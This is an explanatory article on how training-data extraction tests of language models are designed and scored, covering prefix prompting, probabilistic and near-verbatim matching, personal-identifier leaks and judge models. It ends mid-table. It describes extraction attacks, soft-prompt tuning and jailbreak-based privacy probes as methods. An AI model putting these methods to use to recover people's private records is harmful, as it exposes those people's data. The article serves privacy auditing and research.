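# Attacker knowledge and tester knowledge in training-data extraction tests of language models

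## What an extraction test measures, and who knows what

Training-data extraction means prompting a language model so that it outputs text it was trained on. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of web pages, books and code, and sometimes from private records. Most of what they generate is new wording, but some of it is copied from this data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes the first extraction attack on a large language model. The researchers picked 1,800 passages from the output of OpenAI's GPT-2 and found more than 600 of them word for word in its training data. One passage contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

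Developers and academic researchers now test language models for leaks of training data, for both privacy and copyright reasons. They prompt the model and compare its output with the training data, which they often have. A real attacker usually has none of that data. Testers can therefore find a leak that nobody outside the company could obtain, or miss one that an outsider could, depending on where in the test they use what they know.

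### How a model comes to repeat a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The dog barked at the", for example, "cat" may have a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). A decoding rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time, apart from small hardware effects. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often from a shortlist such as the 40 most likely, so the output can change from run to run.

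The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt p and a continuation y of n tokens:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose that at each step of a 50-token passage the correct next token has a probability of 0.99. Sampling will then produce the whole passage in about 60% of runs. If the probability per token is 0.9, this falls to about 0.5%. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage in both cases, because the correct token is still the most likely one at every step. In ordinary prose, many continuations are plausible at each step, so the probability of sampling any one passage of that length is very small.

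These probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model has memorised a piece of training data when its weights encode that piece closely enough that somebody could recover it. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) count a piece as memorised only if an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be recovered. They distinguish memorisation, which happens during training and stays in the weights whether or not anyone prompts the model, from extraction, in which a user deliberately prompts the model into producing the copy.

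A successful extraction is good evidence of memorisation, but a failed one is only weak evidence against it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B by prompting it with the book's first few words. Lemley and Cooper report that a similar attempt on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced a plausible pastiche with some of the right character names. The experiment doesn't show whether the model memorised none of the novel's text or memorised passages that a different prompt would extract.

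### Where the training data enters a test

A tester who has the training data can use it to write the prompt, choose the targets, or check the output. Of these uses, only checking the output gives the simulated attacker no extra knowledge.

A prompt copied from a training record gives the simulated attacker part of that record. The tester's choice of targets also helps the attacker, though less visibly. Suppose a clinic has trained a model on messages from 100 people in a city of 250,000. A tester takes the 100 names from the clinic's list, asks the model for each person's email address, and gets ten right, a leak rate of 10 per cent. An outsider without the list would have to ask about all 250,000 residents. The model would produce some address nearly every time, and the outsider would have no easy way to tell which ten were correct. An attacker who already knows that a particular neighbour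 wrote to the clinic would gain little from the tester's list.

Testers check the output after the model has answered, so nothing they look up at that point can change the answer. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) searched whole training sets for matches to their models' output but kept that data out of the attack. Carlini and colleagues had a stronger safeguard with GPT-2 because OpenAI had never released the training set, so they could not "cheat" by accident. They searched the web for matches, and OpenAI's staff confirmed them.

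The safeguard fails if the tester uses the verdict to shape the attack, for example to choose which of a thousand prompts to keep. The formal model in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) rules this out. The attacker's prompts and final list of guesses may depend on the public part of a record and on the model, but never on the secret. The auditor knows the secret because they planted it, and may run the same attack as long as they use that knowledge only to score the outcome.

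Keeping the roles apart is harder in practice. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, attacked Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences. Their simulated attacker wrote prompts from its own collection of sequences and picked out promising outputs unaided. The evaluators then matched these outputs against training data, a step they describe as "not a membership-query interface" for the attacker. The checking gave the attacker no help, but the attacker's collection was also a slice of the training data. Although this slice was separate from the one used for checking, related genomes share long stretches, so the prompts may have contained more of the answer than an outsider's would. Of 22 recovered segments, 11 remained after the team screened for near-identical sequences in the prompt collection, and four remained under a slightly stricter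 screen.

Even a clean check counts leaks that an attacker might not recognise, because the attacker, unlike the tester, cannot compare outputs with the training data. Attackers can instead look for signs that an output was memorised. Carlini and colleagues ranked outputs by measures such as how much more probable they were under GPT-2 than under a second model, and in their best configuration 67 per cent of the top candidates were genuine training text. Mao and colleagues looked for outputs that kept recurring when they repeated a prompt. Of the 888 groups of similar outputs they selected this way, 85 matched a long training segment, but their attacker could not have identified those 85.

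### Discoverable and extractable

Nasr and colleagues define two kinds of memorisation that differ only in where the prompt comes from. A training example x is *extractably memorised* if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt p that makes the model produce x. When a training example consists of a prefix p followed by a suffix x, x is *discoverably memorised* if the model produces it when prompted with p. Both definitions require Gen(p) = x, where Gen is the model's generation routine.

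Testers usually take 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix, decode greedily and look for an exact match (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026, *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*). *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, describes discoverable extraction as the most widely used measure in both industry and academia. It appeals to testers because they don't have to find prompts that bring out memorised text or work out whether an output is training data, two hard problems that Nasr and colleagues identify.

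The definition of extractable memorisation is closer to the real threat and harder to apply. It depends on what some adversary *could* construct, so no finite set of failed prompts can show that a text is not extractable. It also denies the adversary access to the training set but does not restrict what the prompt may contain, so a sentence counts as extracted even if the prompt supplies it and asks the model to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 2 32B Instruct, when asked to repeat passages, repeated 70.1 per cent of those from its training data and 70.6 per cent of those from after its training. The paper proposes a narrower definition, under which the model must generate the text with a higher probability than comparable unseen text reaches, and must be nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number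 of queries.

How much advantage the true prefix gives a tester over an outsider depends on the data. Anyone who owns a copy of *Harry Potter* can type its opening words, and the *New York Times* supported its lawsuit against OpenAI with prompts taken from its own articles. For a published work, the tester and the outsider can use the same prompt. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) assumes an adversary who has a prefix "known or suspected" to come from the training data, which is reasonable for a novel but much less so for a medical file.

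### What the attacker wants and can see

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, distinguish untargeted from targeted attacks. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to extract any personal identifier the model has memorised, such as an email address or a date of birth, whoever it belongs to. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks a particular person's details and succeeds only if the extracted details belong to that person, so a real address belonging to someone else counts as a failure. The GPT-2 attack was untargeted. Targeted attacks can also aim to extract a chosen work, such as a novel.

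Access to the model is separate from knowledge of the data. Some attackers see only the generated text and have to repeat a prompt many times to learn how likely the model is to give a particular answer. Others also receive the token probabilities and can compare two candidate addresses directly. An attacker with the weights can run the model privately, inspect its internals and choose any decoding rule; *Retracing the Past* (2025) studies untargeted attacks with this level of access. The common label "black-box" is ambiguous, since Carlini and colleagues use it for access that includes probabilities and Mao and colleagues use it for access to text alone. A public chatbot may also filter its output, so a result obtained with probabilities may not apply to someone using a chat window.

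### One record, four prompts

Suppose the clinic took an existing model and trained it further on its patients' messages, a step known as fine-tuning. One invented record reads:

> Name: Doreen Pask. City: Hull. Complaint: numbness in the left hand since March, worse at night. Email: heron1962@example.org

A tester wants to know whether the email address can leak, and has four prompts to choose from.

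| Kind of prompt | Wording | Who could write it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact preceding text | "Name: Doreen Pask. City: Hull. Complaint: numbness in the left hand since March, worse at night. Email:" | The developer, or a tester with the developer's data |
| Redacted copy | "Name: [removed]. City: [removed]. Complaint: numbness in the left hand since March, worse at night. Email:" | Someone with a leaked or redacted copy |
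| Name alone | "The email address of Doreen Pask is" | An acquaintance, or anyone who has come across the name |
| Generic request | "Write a patient's message with contact details." | Anyone |

A discoverable extraction test prompts the model with the exact text that precedes the target in the training data. If the model then produces the address, its weights very probably contain it, because a model would not guess "heron1962" from the rest of the record. But the prompt would help only an unusual attacker, one who has every word up to "Email:" and nothing after it. A thief with the clinic's full file would already have the address.

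A prompt taken from the redacted copy fits a more believable attacker, such as a research partner who received the messages with the identifying details blacked out. *CTIGuardian* (2025) tests fine-tuned models this way. Automatic tools strip sensitive details from the training data, and the prompts come from what is left, on the assumption that the attacker sees only the cleaned version. If the clinic never shared a cleaned version, that assumption fails, and the prompt is again one that only the developer could write. The attacker may also know more than the copy shows. In the strongest setting of Furukawa and Oprea, the attacker holds the redacted record and knows whose it is. For a record as short as Pask's, that is close to having the exact text.

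When the attacker knows only the name, the test begins to resemble what people fear from a model trained on patient messages. An acquaintance might also know the city or the bad hand, and experiments can vary such knowledge step by step. This knowledge makes the result harder to interpret. If the address had been doreen.pask@example.org, an acquaintance might have guessed it without the model. Che and colleagues therefore count everything the attacker knew beforehand towards the guess baseline, which is the chance of naming the secret correctly without help from the model under test.

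The generic request requires no knowledge and cannot target Pask. It may return her message, another patient's, or an invented one, and a reader without the clinic's file could not tell which. A tester can use it to measure untargeted leakage and needs the training data only to check the output.

### Errors in both directions

If the model produces a patient's email address only when prompted with the exact text that preceded it in the training data, reporting that "the model leaks patients' email addresses" overstates what outsiders can get. A tester who tries only the generic request, sees no address and reports the model as safe understates what outsiders can get, since an acquaintance who knows the patient's name might have obtained it.

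Nasr and colleagues report figures that bear on both errors. For GPT-Neo 6B, a model with public training data, they took sequences that earlier researchers had tested with true prefixes and looked for them in the output of an attack that used no training data. True prefixes had recovered 5,010 of the sequences. The attack recovered 1,799 of these, a little over a third, even after several hundred billion tokens of output. A tester who took 5,010 as an estimate of what an outsider could extract would have been far too high, at least for that attack and that amount of output. But the attack also produced 618 sequences that the true prefixes had missed, which shows that discoverable extraction is not a strict upper limit on what an attacker can get, though it is often treated as one. These proportions do not describe the training set as a whole, because the sample contained an unusually large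 share of memorised text. True prefixes recovered 30 per cent of the sample, whereas such tests recover roughly 1 per cent of the training data in many models.

A test with one fixed prompt can miss much of the training data that an attacker could extract by trying other prompts or using several saved versions of the model. ChatGPT seemed to reveal almost no training data until Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that raised its rate of copied output about 150-fold. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites 2025 work by More and colleagues in which changing the prompt and having access to several saved versions of a model increased the risk of extraction.

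A single test can overstate what a real attacker could extract in one respect and understate it in another. Nasr and colleagues suspect that prompting with the true prefixes missed the 618 sequences because the earlier researchers used greedy decoding, which allows only one output per prefix. The simulated attacker in such a test has 50 tokens of a private record, which hardly any outsider would have, but gets only one try, while a real attacker could sample the same prompt a thousand times.

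## How a leak is counted

Most tests count a leak only when the model is given 50 tokens of a training record and, decoding greedily, reproduces the next 50 exactly. Cooper and colleagues note in their study of books that developers use this rule in the reports that accompany new models. The lengths vary somewhat, and in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) cite tests with prefixes of up to 500 tokens and others with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token continuation.

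A model is unlikely to reproduce a long suffix that it has not memorised. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended. With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.84 per cent of the later ones, which the model could not have memorised. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore text that was predictable rather than memorised. With 50-token suffixes, the two rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the 0.04 per cent came from a single passage whose text turned out to be in the training data.

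### One query or many

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, and a single wrong token can make that answer fail an exact-match test. Hayes and colleagues show this with a training example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The first 36 tokens of the greedy output matched the true suffix. At the 37th, the correct token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding picked a different one, and the output never returned to the true suffix. Under the exact-match rule, this counted as no leak. Yet a user who sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step would have had a 16.2 per cent chance of receiving the whole suffix on each query, or about one in six.

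Their alternative is to count over repeated queries. If one query produces the suffix with probability q, then n independent queries all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

P(at least one hit in n queries) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each query has probability q of producing the suffix, an attacker needs n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) queries to produce it at least once with probability p. If q is 1 per cent, 230 queries give a 90 per cent chance. Greedy decoding may still miss the same suffix, because it produces the suffix every time if the correct token is the most likely one at all 50 positions, and never otherwise.

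Instead of running the 230 queries, the tester can feed the model the prefix and the true suffix together in one pass, read off the probability of each suffix token, and multiply these to get q. This shortcut is called teacher forcing. The tester uses the suffix only to score, so the simulated attacker gains nothing from it. Hayes and colleagues checked the shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by sampling 1,000 outputs for each, and the observed frequencies agreed with the calculated probabilities.

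They then applied both rules to 10,000 examples from a public collection of emails from the US energy company Enron. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of them from Pythia 2.8B. With unlimited queries, the rate levelled off at 9.04 per cent, nearly seven times as much. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling, whatever the number of queries, so the choice of rule changed which model looked safer.

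The higher figures are upper limits for an attacker who can query the model any number of times. For someone who queries it only a few times, even the greedy rate can be too high. The greedy rate for Pythia 2.8B was 1.3 per cent. When a tester counted a suffix only if a user had at least a 50 per cent chance of seeing it, the rate took about 17 tries per prompt to reach that level. When the required chance was 99.9 per cent, it took about 170.

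Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no particular n or p. They suggest setting n to the number of queries an attacker could make, which a provider can influence by limiting queries per user. Later work often fixes a minimum q of 0.001, or one expected hit in a thousand samples. Such permissive rules might count lucky guesses as leaks, so Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 unseen emails from a spam-classification dataset. Even after 500,000 queries, only 0.3 per cent of these had a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 per cent of the Enron examples. These emails are only a loose match for Enron's business messages, though, and held-out Enron messages would have been a better control.

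A model can have memorised a passage yet pose no practical risk of leaking it if the probability of generating it is far below 0.001. Cooper and colleagues found book passages with probabilities around 10⁻²¹, which is still higher than for comparable unseen text and is therefore evidence that the model had memorised them. At a thousand queries a second, an attacker would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of generating one such passage.

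The formula also counts a success whenever the right text appears among the n outputs, whether or not the attacker can tell which output it is. Hayes and colleagues argue that attackers often can tell, because they can check a phone number or credit card number by using it. An attacker looking for a patient's diagnosis usually has no such check. After 230 queries at q = 1 per cent, such an attacker would have two or three correct answers on average, mixed with well over 200 wrong ones.

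### Near-verbatim matches

An exact-match rule rejects an output that differs from the true text by a single punctuation mark. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Meta's Llama 1 13B, prompted with the start of a passage, continues it correctly but ends on an ellipsis where the novel has a full stop. Near-verbatim scoring accepts such an output if its edit distance from the true suffix is small, typically at most five tokens in 50. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

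Under greedy decoding this takes almost no computation, since there is only one output to compare. Calculating a probability takes much more, because the tester has to add up the probabilities of every continuation within the tolerance. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact text has a probability of 0.143, the version with the ellipsis 0.148 and a third variant 0.067. These three add up to 0.358, and there are many others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token suffix in two positions or fewer, which is too many to score.

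The tester could instead sample many outputs and count how many nearly match the suffix. This works but is slow, because a test may cover thousands of suffixes and each can need many samples. For a suffix with a near-verbatim probability of 0.001, the researchers think a reliable estimate requires roughly 100,000 samples, which would contain about 100 near-verbatim matches.

Their cheaper method, decoding-constrained beam search, looks only at the most probable continuations:

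1. The program gives the model the true prefix and takes the 40 most likely next tokens, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, as the sampler would.
2. It keeps the 20 most probable continuations so far and extends each with its own 40 most likely next tokens, which makes 800 candidates.
3. It again keeps the best 20 and repeats the extension until the continuations are 50 tokens long. After the last token it keeps all 800.
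4. It compares these with the true suffix and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits.

The total is a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability, because each probability in the sum is exact and any continuation the search discarded could only have added to it. The bound is useful because memorised text usually stays close to the model's top choices. For a 50-token continuation to reach a probability of 0.001, its tokens must have an average probability of about 0.87, and it can depart from the model's top choice at most nine times. Such a continuation will usually stay among the best 20. The search takes about as much computation as 20 samples, and on one *Gatsby* passage it captured 89.4 per cent of the probability that the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples.

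A faster variant also drops any partial continuation that can no longer end within five edits of the true suffix. No attacker could do this, because it requires knowing the suffix. But the method only measures how often an ordinary sampler would produce the text, so knowing the suffix does not inflate the result.

For OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, the share that counted as extracted depended on the rule as follows:

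| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most inclusive rule gave an extraction rate about four times that of the standard rule, while the rates for held-out articles stayed close to zero. In tests of the much larger Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, near-verbatim scoring added 1,606 passages whose probability of an exact match was below the 0.001 threshold. The sampler could not have produced the exact text of 1,289 of these. Many of the differences from the original text were trivial, such as a space beside a dash.

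### Whose email address is it?

Allowing five edits in 50 tokens is reasonable for a novel but much less suitable for a message containing a phone number, because the five wrong tokens may be the phone number. Exact matching, on the other hand, records no leak if the model garbles the greeting but gets the number right. Tests for personal identifiers therefore usually look for the identifier itself and ignore the text around it.

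Tests differ in what they count as a leak. Suppose a tester asks a clinic's model for the email address of a patient, Doreen Pask. The model might give an invented address in the right format, another patient's real address, or hers, heron1962@example.org. A test that checks only the format counts all three as leaks. A tester who compares the answers with the training data can rule out the invented address, but can rule out the other patient's address only by also knowing which address goes with which name.

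A model can produce many more plausible strings than real ones. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-Neo 1.3B with 5,000 prompts such as "please send an email to". An average run produced 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were Enron addresses from the model's training data. Of 939 apparent phone numbers, 15 were real. An earlier experiment with the same model and number of prompts had reported 245 addresses and 27 phone numbers, without separating real ones from invented ones. The verified counts are somewhat too low because the researchers checked only against Enron and would have missed real addresses from elsewhere in the training data, but a tester who reported all 1,632 addresses as leaks would still have been wrong about nearly all of them.

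Makhlouf and colleagues point out that a model may guess an email address that appears in its training data by following a pattern such as first.last@enron.com. They still count this as a leak, because the model has revealed a real person's contact detail. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) is stricter and counts a value only if it comes from a training record and the base model does not also produce it. Testers can also measure coincidence directly with held-out data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), which tests models that fill gaps in a text, the most successful attack recovered 6.33 per cent of email addresses from Enron messages used in fine-tuning and 0.11 per cent of those from messages that were not. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) also measures how much the recovered value overlaps with cues in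 the prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether a leak has to link the recovered value to a person. Furukawa and Oprea require the link, as any targeted attack must. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) counts a real value recovered without its owner, on the grounds that an attacker can often find the owner later from public information. That seems right for a phone number or for an email address that contains a name, but it is much less convincing for a date of birth, which thousands of people share and which means little until the attacker knows whose it is.

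### Lists of guesses

A targeted attack often ends with a ranked list of candidates. Some tests count only the top candidate. For example, the attack in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) generates possible values, ranks them by how well each fits the sentence, and returns the best. Other tests use Recall@N, the share of targets whose true value is among the attack's first N guesses.

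Furukawa and Oprea report it for lists of 5, 25 and 50. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on medical conversations to which they had added invented identities, and then attacked it knowing only each person's name. They also ran the attack on the base model, which had never seen the records:

| Detail sought | Model | Recall@5 | Recall@25 | Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Fine-tuned | 4.64% | 14.10% | 15.85% |
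| Email address | Base | 2.54% | 6.57% | 7.88% |
| City | Fine-tuned | 2.48% | 9.18% | 15.74% |
| City | Base | 0.44% | 7.14% | 11.08% |

About half of the success on email addresses at N = 50 was therefore possible without the training data, presumably because many addresses resemble their owners' names. For cities the share was about 70 per cent, even though Furukawa and Oprea had left out New York and Los Angeles, which the base model guessed for almost everyone. By subtracting the base model's rate, they estimate that fine-tuning added about 8 percentage points for email addresses and under 5 for cities. Recall@50 for dates of birth was 0.19 per cent, about what fifty random guesses would achieve if birth dates were spread evenly over 70 years.

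A Recall@50 of 15.85 per cent means that for 100 people the attacker holds 5,000 candidate addresses, about 16 of which are right. The tester can pick these out because they have the answers, but the attacker doesn't know which are right and has to try the candidates one by one. How practical that is depends on the detail and its use. A spammer can write to all 50 addresses at almost no cost. Someone who wants to send a blackmail letter, or who has to give a date of birth to a bank that locks the account after three wrong answers, gets little from a list of 50. For them, Recall@1 or perhaps Recall@5 is the relevant figure, and in this experiment Recall@5 was below 5 per cent for every kind of detail.

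N is also separate from the number of queries. An attacker may send thousands of queries to produce a list of five good guesses. *PII-Scope* (2024), a comparison of attacks on personal identifiers, found that single-query attacks considerably understate leakage. Extraction rates from a pretrained model rose by up to five times with more sophisticated methods and a limited budget of repeated queries.

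### Automatic judges

All these ways of verifying an identifier require a list of true values. Testers who lack one, or whose free-form answers can't be scored by a simple search, increasingly have another model judge whether a response reveals private information. Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyEvalClaw*, examined how well such judges agree. They wrote 25,000 prompts asking for details such as tax numbers or medical records for 50 people, most of them named in the Enron emails. The prompts used 55 jailbreak techniques, which are ways of getting around a model's training to refuse. Five models answered every prompt, producing 125,000 prompt-response pairs. The judges included guard models, which developers train to flag unsafe text, and general language models instructed to look for privacy leaks.

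The judges often reached different verdicts on the same response. The large run had no human labels, so it could not show which verdicts were right. The researchers therefore had people label 350 of the pairs, and 218 were labelled as disclosures. The majority vote of 12 guard models agreed with these labels 50.69 per cent of the time. Labelling every pair a disclosure would have scored 62 per cent. The majority vote of five general models reached 70.36 per cent, and the best single one reached 80.34 per cent. The researchers' own system, which can decode text and query several judges before giving a verdict, reached 85.43 per cent with its stronger underlying model. The general models named as judges in the paper have at most 8 billion parameters, so a current frontier model might do better.

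Some of the disagreements came from plain errors. One response to a request for a woman's tax number was text encoded in Base64 that decodes to "Aladdin:open sesame". One guard model reported that it decoded to 123456789 and looked like a tax number, and several others flagged it without decoding it. In other cases the judges interpreted the response correctly but applied different definitions of a leak. When a model wrote that a man's loan number was "[REDACTED]", three of the six guard models shown labeled the response safe and three harmful. They also split over a science-fiction story whose characters plot to find a man's bank account number but never state it, and over advice to contact the authorities to obtain somebody's document number.

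None of this establishes whether a disclosed value is true. As far as Nakka and colleagues know, the details they asked about never appeared in the Enron emails, so a confident answer was probably invented. Their judges' verdicts show whether a response looks like a disclosure, not whether it contains training data, so a leak rate based on them would have the same weakness as one based on counting strings in the right format.

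### Averages and individuals

Whatever the scoring rule, testers usually report one rate for a whole sample of records, and very different risks can produce the same rate. Suppose the clinic's model gives a patient's correct email address in 1 per cent of queries, averaged over 100 patients. It might give one patient's address every time and never give anyone else's, or it might give each patient's address one time in a hundred. After 230 queries about each patient, the model would have exposed one person in the first case and about 90 in the second.

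Real leaks are closer to the first case. Makhlouf and colleagues pooled 63 runs on seven models and found that the runs had recovered 2.1 per cent of the Enron email addresses in the training data. They recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred only once (0.2 per cent) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred 50 times or more (26.9 per cent). An address may repeat this often because, for example, every reply copies a signature that contains it. The overall rate of 2.1 per cent is about ten times too high for a person whose address appears once and more than ten times too low for someone whose address appears 50 times or more.

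A rate also counts every hit equally. A model that reproduces the standard confidentiality notice from 100 messages has the same exact-match score as one that reproduces 100 diagnoses. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't make this distinction, and recommend measuring personal identifiers separately. They also suggest adjusting the threshold to the harm. A developer might release a model that will almost certainly produce a stock phrase within a few queries, but not one that has a small chance of producing someone's phone number within thousands of queries.

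## Prompts copied from the training data

In most tests, the prompt is the beginning of a real training record, however the output is scored. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) made this the standard design. The earlier attack on GPT-2 had identified about 600 memorised passages in 40 gigabytes of training text, which proved that leaks happen but did little to show how much a model has memorised. To get closer to the total, the researchers stopped testing as outsiders and took their prompts from the training data.

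"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" mainly studies GPT-Neo, a family of open models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and the Pile, the 825-gigabyte public text collection it was trained on. Testing the whole Pile would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so the researchers tested only a small part. They prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of a sequence and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced those tokens exactly.

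Carlini and colleagues drew two samples from the Pile. One was uniformly random, and the other contained 1,000 sequences at each level of duplication, such as 1,000 that appeared six to eight times and 1,000 that appeared 724 to 861 times. A uniform sample would have contained hardly any of the most repeated sequences. In the second sample, a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sequences, and the rate also rose steadily with the number of copies. The largest model reproduced 33 per cent of the sequences when the prompt was 50 tokens long and 65 per cent when it was 450.

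The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. It completed about 6 per cent of them correctly, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Most of what GPT-Neo reproduced was therefore memorised and not merely predictable. Larger models reproduce more than smaller ones within a family, but this pattern does not hold between families. Meta's OPT models were trained on a deduplicated collection that only partly overlaps with the Pile, and the 66-billion-parameter version reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did.

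### Why a longer prefix finds more

A short prefix may fit many training texts. Thousands of numbers could follow "My phone number is", and greedy decoding returns only one of them. A few hundred more tokens can narrow the possibilities to a single document. An additional check by Carlini and colleagues supports this explanation. Among sequences that appeared 100 times, 15.8 per cent of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6 per cent, when joined to their prompt, formed a passage that occurred somewhere in the Pile. In about half of these cases, the model had continued the prefix with a different training text that began the same way.

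A longer prefix might also make the suffix easier to guess, which would inflate the rate without any memorisation. Cooper and colleagues tested this in their study of books, using prefixes of up to 800 tokens. For a novel published after Meta trained Llama 3.1, no suffix came near their threshold at any prefix length, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Longer prefixes did bring out more memorised text from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which is in the training data. The extractable share rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token ones.

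Prompting with training data extracts more text, but the tester must already have some of that data. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker will probably never obtain a string that a model outputs only after an exact 100-token prompt. They suggest that providers could reduce the risk by limiting the length of prompts. But they conclude that auditors probably need to prompt with training data, because the researchers knew of no other way to find the text that is hardest to extract. They describe their test as measuring the worst case, "something that a practical attack cannot necessarily do".

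### Targets chosen because they leak

A tester's choice of records can raise the measured extraction rate even more than a long prefix does. Google's research arm released the public LM-Extraction benchmark, which contains 15,000 pairs of 50-token prefixes and suffixes from the Pile. The Training Data Extraction Challenge used this benchmark, and its contestants attacked GPT-Neo 1.3B, according to *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*.

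*ETHICIST* (Zhang, Wen and Huang, 2023) describes how the benchmark's makers selected the prefix-suffix pairs. Each prefix has only one continuation in the Pile, and the model must already reproduce the suffix exactly when given some true prefix, which may be longer than 50 tokens. Every target was therefore known to be extractable, and only someone with the training data could have compiled the list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that this selection makes the extraction rate higher than it would be for randomly selected prefixes.

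The effect is large. These results all come from true prefixes taken from the Pile:

| How the testers chose the targets | Model | Length of prefix | Suffixes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | GPT-Neo 6B | 950 tokens | 7% |
| Equal numbers at each level of duplication | GPT-Neo 6B | 50 tokens | 33% |
| Already known to be extractable | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 50 tokens | 51% |

The highest rate comes from the smaller model with a short prefix. Part of the difference comes from decoding, since the last test sampled several outputs per prefix and kept the most probable. But most of it must come from how the targets were selected. The benchmark is a reasonable way to compare two attacks, but its rates don't measure how likely the model is to leak a particular patient's or author's text.

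*ETHICIST*, Zhang and colleagues' attack, raised the figure from 51 to 62.8 per cent. It places a "soft prompt", a series of 100 learned vectors, before the true prefix. The researchers tuned these vectors on 12,600 other pairs from the benchmark. An attacker would need the model's weights and a supply of known training passages to do the same. The researchers argue that the second requirement is reasonable because large training sets contain public web pages, as the Pile does, but a training set made up of a clinic's messages would not contain them.

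An attacker needs no such knowledge to choose the final answer. The attack samples 100 suffixes for each prefix and ranks them by probability and by how often each one recurs. When the final choice was correct, it had appeared in 85 of the 100 samples on average, compared with 30 when it was wrong. If an attacker sorted the answers to all 1,000 test prefixes by confidence, 538 correct ones would appear before the hundredth mistake. An attacker can therefore often tell when an answer is correct, although wrong answers would be far more common in a random sample of records, where most suffixes are not memorised.

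### Two hundred books

Averages over random passages are also of little use to the author of a particular book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested 200 whole books on 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers drew 100 books at random and chose the other 100 deliberately, including works by authors who were suing Meta and titles ranging from popular to obscure.

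For each book, a program takes the first 100 tokens and calculates the probability that the model, given the first 50, will produce the next 50 (the suffix). It then moves ten characters forward and repeats the calculation until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The researchers report coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen threshold. Because the passages overlap so heavily, coverage measures each character from its most favourable starting point, which an attacker wouldn't know in advance.

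Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It reproduced only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, but its coverage of George Orwell's *1984* was almost complete at the usual threshold of 0.001. The next table uses stricter thresholds and compares two books that were in the training data of all three models:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
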